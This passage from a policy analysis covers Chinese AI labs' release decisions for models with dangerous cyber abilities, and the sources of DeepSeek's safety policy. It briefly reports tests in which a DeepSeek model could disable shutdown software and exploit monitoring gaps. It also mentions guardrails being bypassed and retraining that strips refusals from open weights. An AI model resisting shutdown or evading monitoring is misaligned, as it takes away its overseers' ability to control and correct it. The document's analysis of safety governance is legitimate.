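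- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that would make the harm possible.

Other frameworks consider similar questions, but this three-part scheme is characteristic of the Shanghai work. DeepSeek's use of it is therefore much better evidence of influence than a general statement about preventing misuse. DeepSeek also goes further than citing the scheme, because its evaluators are supposed to use it when they make decisions about real models.

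DeepSeek adopted the laboratory's way of analysing danger, but not all of its advice on when to hold a model back. The zones in the framework's first version apply regardless of what a developer's competitors have released. DeepSeek first compares its model with competitors' models, and requires the red-line analysis only if its own is at least as capable as the strongest open one. It can also publish an L2 model's weights if the committee agrees, even if the framework would put that model in the yellow zone.

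### American precedents and Chinese committee rules

The comparison with existing open models has a precedent at OpenAI. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI checked whether their dangerous abilities went far beyond those of models already available to download, including one of DeepSeek's. Meta's 2025 framework included a similar test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. DeepSeek may have learned from these companies directly. CAICT, which pointed Chinese signatories to American risk policies in 2025, may also have given it some encouragement.

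OpenAI's tests were tougher in one important way, because the company retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before measuring what it could do. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe switching off the service filters, but not retraining the model. Someone with the weights can do both, and retraining a model to stop refusing is often cheap. A test that only removes the filters could therefore make the open model look safer than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker.

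The policy appeared in the same week as news about American laboratories slowing down. Cheng reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced measures that Tuesday, two days before the policy. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have written 12 pages and set up a committee in two days, but the news might have influenced when it published the policy.

The idea for DeepSeek's ethics committee comes from Chinese rules. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial rules for ethics reviews of scientific research. They require an organisation to set up an ethics committee if its AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, with one chair and one or more deputies. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, one chair and two deputies, according to Liu Xiaojie.

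Chinese law may therefore explain why the committee exists, but not all of its powers. The 2023 rules deal mainly with research projects and do not require a company to compare its weights with Moonshot's or to withhold them above a certain level. DeepSeek seems to have taken a type of committee that the law already required and given it a new job.

The 2023 rules also require some members to come from outside the organisation. DeepSeek draws its members from management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. If that is the full membership, it doesn't seem to meet the requirement.

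There is less sign of TC260's influence. TC260's latest framework warns that developers lose control of weights once people download them, and DeepSeek is clearly worried about this too, but any company that publishes weights would already know it. None of the news accounts says the policy refers to TC260, although a policy written mainly to please CAC would have had good reason to do so. The four risks also leave out politically forbidden content, CAC's main concern when it approves chatbots.

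### Whether a state institute gets a say

No published account describes a right for a state institute to test a model, advise on its release or approve it. The committee could invite a scientist from the Shanghai laboratory but would not have to follow their advice.

DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases. This should reduce the pressure on evaluators to find that a model is safe. But the committee includes managers and members of the product and operations teams, all of whom may want a model released quickly. Liu Xiaojie doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

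An institute would also find it hard to check a decision afterwards. DeepSeek says it will state in each model's public description which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. But it does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision, so outsiders might have to accept the safety margin without being able to check it.

Under the 2023 ethics rules, the authorities arrange an expert review of certain listed activities in addition to the organisation's own. Specialists from a state institute could serve on the expert panel, though DeepSeek would then be legally bound by the review.

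### Deference, borrowing or preparation

Preparation for EU regulation seems to explain most of the policy. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy. A company can use the EU's code of practice for these models without signing it, although, according to the code, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

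DeepSeek's choice of Concordia AI as its outside tester fits this explanation. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. Concordia AI cites this as one reason to trust its assessment of V4 Pro. But DeepSeek may have chosen it simply because it was experienced, nearby and Chinese.

The policy omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which is some evidence against the EU explanation, since a company that wanted to satisfy EU regulators would normally cover them. DeepSeek might also have taken the EU's definitions second-hand, from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework or from Concordia AI. If version 2.0 contains the same lists in the same order, more of the policy comes from the Shanghai laboratory than it appears.

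DeepSeek may also have been preparing for Chinese regulators. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October would restrict some models with world-leading capabilities, and L3 rests on a similar idea. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of open models, though it was not doing so. A procedure for withholding its most dangerous weights would give a company something useful to show the ministries.

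Test results may also have influenced the policy. In late October, a Chinese AI-safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also described stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. DeepSeek therefore had some reason to take loss of control seriously even without government pressure.

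The Shanghai part of the policy is best described as borrowing. DeepSeek needed a way to judge whether a model was close to causing a catastrophe, and it used an existing Chinese method. It could have used OpenAI's levels or written its own, so the Shanghai framework had some influence. But there is no public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory advised DeepSeek to adopt the policy, or that DeepSeek has withheld a model because of the red lines.

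Even DeepSeek's borrowing from the framework may reflect a private adviser's influence more than the state's. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and was working for DeepSeek shortly before the policy came out, so it could easily have recommended its own method. The laboratory's separate influence would be easier to see if a later version of the framework added a stricter red line, neither the EU nor a Chinese regulator required it, and DeepSeek adopted it even though that meant keeping a competitive model's weights private.

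## Release decisions on models with dangerous abilities

DeepSeek's policy describes what the company would do with a dangerous model. Between August and December 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each had a model whose hacking abilities put its release in doubt, and each held something back. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies made these decisions themselves, and none publicly credited a state institute. The table also includes ByteDance, which changed its organisation but is not known to have held back a model.

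| Company and model | What it did | Reason it gave | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August) | Delayed the weights by about two weeks | Security checks and stronger safeguards | Selected security partners got early access |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Removed hacking data from the training | To avoid extending the frontier of cyber ability with open weights | None known |
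| ByteDance (October) | Set up a safety department | None known | None known |
| MiniMax, M4 (December) | Weakened the public version and delayed the weights | Dangerous abilities found in its own tests | A third-party evaluator, not named |

### GLM-5.3 and its hacking scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

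GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came entirely from later training. The scores below are Z.ai's own. The GLM-5.2 scores come from *GLM-5.3*, the model card Z.ai posted with the weights.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding security flaws in code and confirming them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
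| ExploitGym, two hours | Number of attack-building tasks completed | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Number of attack-building tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 is Anthropic's Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen attribute the table's last column to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's card labels the same figures Fable 5. If the figures came from the version with safeguards, GLM-5.3 may be further behind Mythos 5 than the table shows.

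GLM-5.3's CyberGym score alone gave Z.ai little reason to delay its release, since another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813, scored 83.3 percent on the same test. GLM-5.3 improved more at building attacks. It more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score and completed over three times as many tasks in six hours.

Z.ai wrote on the card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai wanted a model that was good at security work, and it seems to have got one that was better at attacking than it had planned.

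### What the two weeks produced

Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

Most of these safeguards protect only the version that Z.ai hosts, because refusal training is the only one that goes with the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

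Selected partners got access first, in controlled environments. Neither Axios nor Baptista and Chen name them. Bitdoze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a slide deck about the launch, mentions tests on real code with "security teams in China". The obvious candidates for these partners are the universities and security firms that worked with Z.ai to find flaws in other people's software. That search covered 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It is unclear whether any partner also checked that GLM-5.3 was safe to publish.

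Z.ai did publish the weights, and the model card shows 410,074 downloads in a month. The card omits the findings of the safety review, including which dangers Z.ai tested for, how often the safeguards failed and what the company changed. The hacking scores on the card are the same as on launch day, so either Z.ai did not repeat the tests after its safety work or the work did not change the scores.

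One user's complaint is weak evidence that the published model is more cautious. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on the site that hosts the weights, the user wrote that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than its predecessor and worded its refusals just like Claude's. The user suspected that Z.ai had trained the model on material containing Claude's refusals. If so, some of the caution may have come from the training data rather than the two weeks of safety work.

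The delay did not apply to the whole model family, since Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on the day it announced that model. This would make sense if Flash was much worse at building attacks. If it wasn't, the delay for the main model looks less like a settled safety procedure.

### Who might have wanted the delay

No public account of the launch mentions a state institute testing GLM-5.3 before its release or asking Z.ai to delay it. The model card credits two outside evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Proximal, and neither is a Chinese state institute. The closest known link is still Tsinghua's part in the search for flaws.

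American influence is easier to see. Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's promise to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process" echoed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos. Wagner called Z.ai's plan a Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset. Unlike Anthropic, which restricts Mythos indefinitely, Z.ai restricted access only briefly before open release.

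Z.ai also had reason to worry about Washington. RANE (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon said researchers had got past Mythos 5's guardrails. CAISI then found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks on known flaws. By August the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, and Z.ai was winning customers among Western developers. Training the next model to refuse malicious tasks was a sensible response.

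China's Ministry of Commerce had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's summary of a late-July press report. The talks may have made Z.ai more careful, but it released the weights to everyone, and a company acting on the ministry's concern would have kept them from foreigners.

The delay may also have been partly routine. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between releasing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights in July, apparently without giving a safety reason, and Z.ai's was only about three days longer. The announcement also brought Z.ai a lot of attention at a useful time. A Bloomberg analyst quoted by eWeek called the company's commercial footing "completely unsustainable".

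Z.ai's own test results best explain why it paused, and Anthropic's programme best explains the form the pause took. A two-week pause is a minor concession, but Z.ai's public promise of a safety review gives outsiders a reason to ask for the results next time.

### Moonshot takes hacking out of the training data

Moonshot went further in one respect by reducing the ability itself. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. It kept the general coding data. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the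 restrictions.

K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. An attacker who downloads the weights would have to retrain the model to recover the missing skill, which is harder than removing a filter. But K3.1 Pro still passed four-fifths of the test and did better than the model it replaced.

Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's release levels, this limit is relative to existing models. It is also loose, because if "absolute frontier" includes closed models such as Mythos, Moonshot could publish the best open hacking model in the world without breaking it.

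Moonshot must have decided to filter its data before the ministries published the draft export controls, because it could hardly have filtered the data, trained a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters and tested it in the eight days that followed. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have learned of the controls in advance, because officials had been meeting AI companies since July, or it may have reacted to that month's British and American finding that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended networks.

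Advice from a state institute is a less likely explanation for Moonshot's filtering. Moonshot is not on CAICT's list of pledge signatories, and none of the institutes is known to have recommended this kind of filtering to it. Of the three companies, Moonshot has the fewest visible ties to the institutes but took the most durable safety measure, which suggests that a developer's willingness to limit a model has little to do with how often it cooperates with the institutes.

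Much less is known about ByteDance. Concordia AI listed the company's new safety department among the topics of its 15 October briefing, two weeks before it covered Moonshot's restrictions. There is no public evidence yet on whether the department can stop a release. There are two reasonable guesses about why ByteDance created it. The company may be preparing for regulation, since it was among those the commerce ministry had consulted about model weights, or it may be copying other large AI companies.

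### MiniMax M4 and the approved institutions

MiniMax put M4 online on 3 December but did not publish the weights. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, the company plans to publish them once its own staff and an outside evaluator have checked the model's safety, and it hopes this will take only a few weeks. MiniMax reduced some cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. Ma describes the recipients as "compliant domestic research institutions".

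MiniMax restricted M4 because of its own test results, including the attacks on its own infrastructure. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that the company had also used an internal model called MIM to find attacks on encryption schemes, and published those attacks on 20 November. MIM solved 55 of 94 previously unsolved puzzles in one code-breaking challenge. It also broke several schemes that cryptographers had submitted to competitions, but not the standards that protect most internet traffic.

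AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, attributes similar results to an M4 model, which may be closely related to MIM. MiniMax has published MIM's attack code but not the model, and qualified researchers can ask for access by email.

The American warnings came too late to have caused MiniMax's restrictions. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called on 2 December for an immediate move to stronger encryption because of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies, and two days later the Financial Times reported that the agency had asked American laboratories to pause such research. MiniMax had already withheld MIM in November, and it could not have prepared a weakened M4 that quickly.

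The export controls explain who can get M4's restricted abilities better than safety concerns do. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, well above the size at which the draft rules could require a licence. A safety concern would not explain why the recipients must be domestic, since a German security firm could use the Cyber edition to defend its customers just as well as a Chinese one. MiniMax probably weakened the public model because of its test results, and probably limited the restricted abilities to Chinese institutions because of the expected rules.

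MiniMax may have found it easier to delay releasing M4's weights because customers have to use its paid service until the weights come out. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported that M4 scored level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on a leading index of general ability. Z.ai's delay was more likely to cost it sales, because it gave GLM-5.3 only to selected partners at first.

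State institutes could have two roles here. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT might be among the institutions that receive the Cyber edition, which would give them a more powerful tool but no say over the release. Either might also be the third-party evaluator. If MiniMax kept the weights back longer because of that evaluator's findings, that would be the first known case of full deference by one of the eight developers. But MiniMax could just as well have hired a private evaluator, as DeepSeek did. It is unclear who approves the institutions, and if a ministry does, their access is a matter of regulation.

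### What a private intervention would look like

Suppose a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory calls Northbank, the invented start-up, and warns that its new model can break into hospital networks. Four days later, Northbank announces the model and says it will spend two weeks on safety work before publishing the weights. It does not mention the call, so to the public the company appears to be acting on its own initiative.

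A call like that could still leave traces:

- **A changed date.** Northbank might have promised the weights for Friday and then postponed them. Z.ai announced its delay together with the model, so there is no earlier public date to compare.
- **An oddly specific safeguard.** Northbank might block one narrow kind of attack, and the laboratory might later publish a test of exactly that attack.
- **Results from an unreleased version.** The laboratory might report how the model behaved before Northbank added the safeguards, which it could know only with the company's help.
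- **A leak.** An employee might tell a journalist about the call.

In the United States, evidence of government requests to AI companies often becomes public quickly. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* reports that OpenAI publicly cited a government request when it limited access to GPT-5.6 in June. Newspapers reported the NSA's request to the laboratories within days. A Chinese company that sells abroad has less reason to volunteer this information.

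Private contacts leak in China too. The commerce ministry's talks about weights became public because people involved spoke to reporters. If an institute had stopped a major release, or regularly approved such releases, there is a fair chance the press would have reported it by now. The lack of reports is therefore moderately good evidence against large or frequent interventions. It is much weaker evidence against a quiet technical warning, which might take only one phone call and not be newsworthy.

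Denials and official accounts don't settle the matter either. Laboratory heads told Graylin that they felt no pressure, but their statements were a poor guide to what the ministries were preparing. Ma's article in the state-run Global Times quotes a Beijing professor, Liu Wei, who called the companies' new restrictions "self-initiated". A state newspaper could easily have praised a state laboratory if one had been involved, so the quotation is slight evidence that none had a hidden role. But the paper also has reason to present Chinese companies as acting responsibly without being told to.

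A company may also respond to a political signal that wasn't aimed at it. DigiChina noted that Xi's July speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. That same month, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were warning a regulatory shift might be imminent. Managers at Z.ai or Moonshot could have read both and become more cautious without speaking to an official or an institute. Such a response would leave even less evidence than a phone call, and the company would be anticipating the government's wishes rather than deferring to an institute's expertise.
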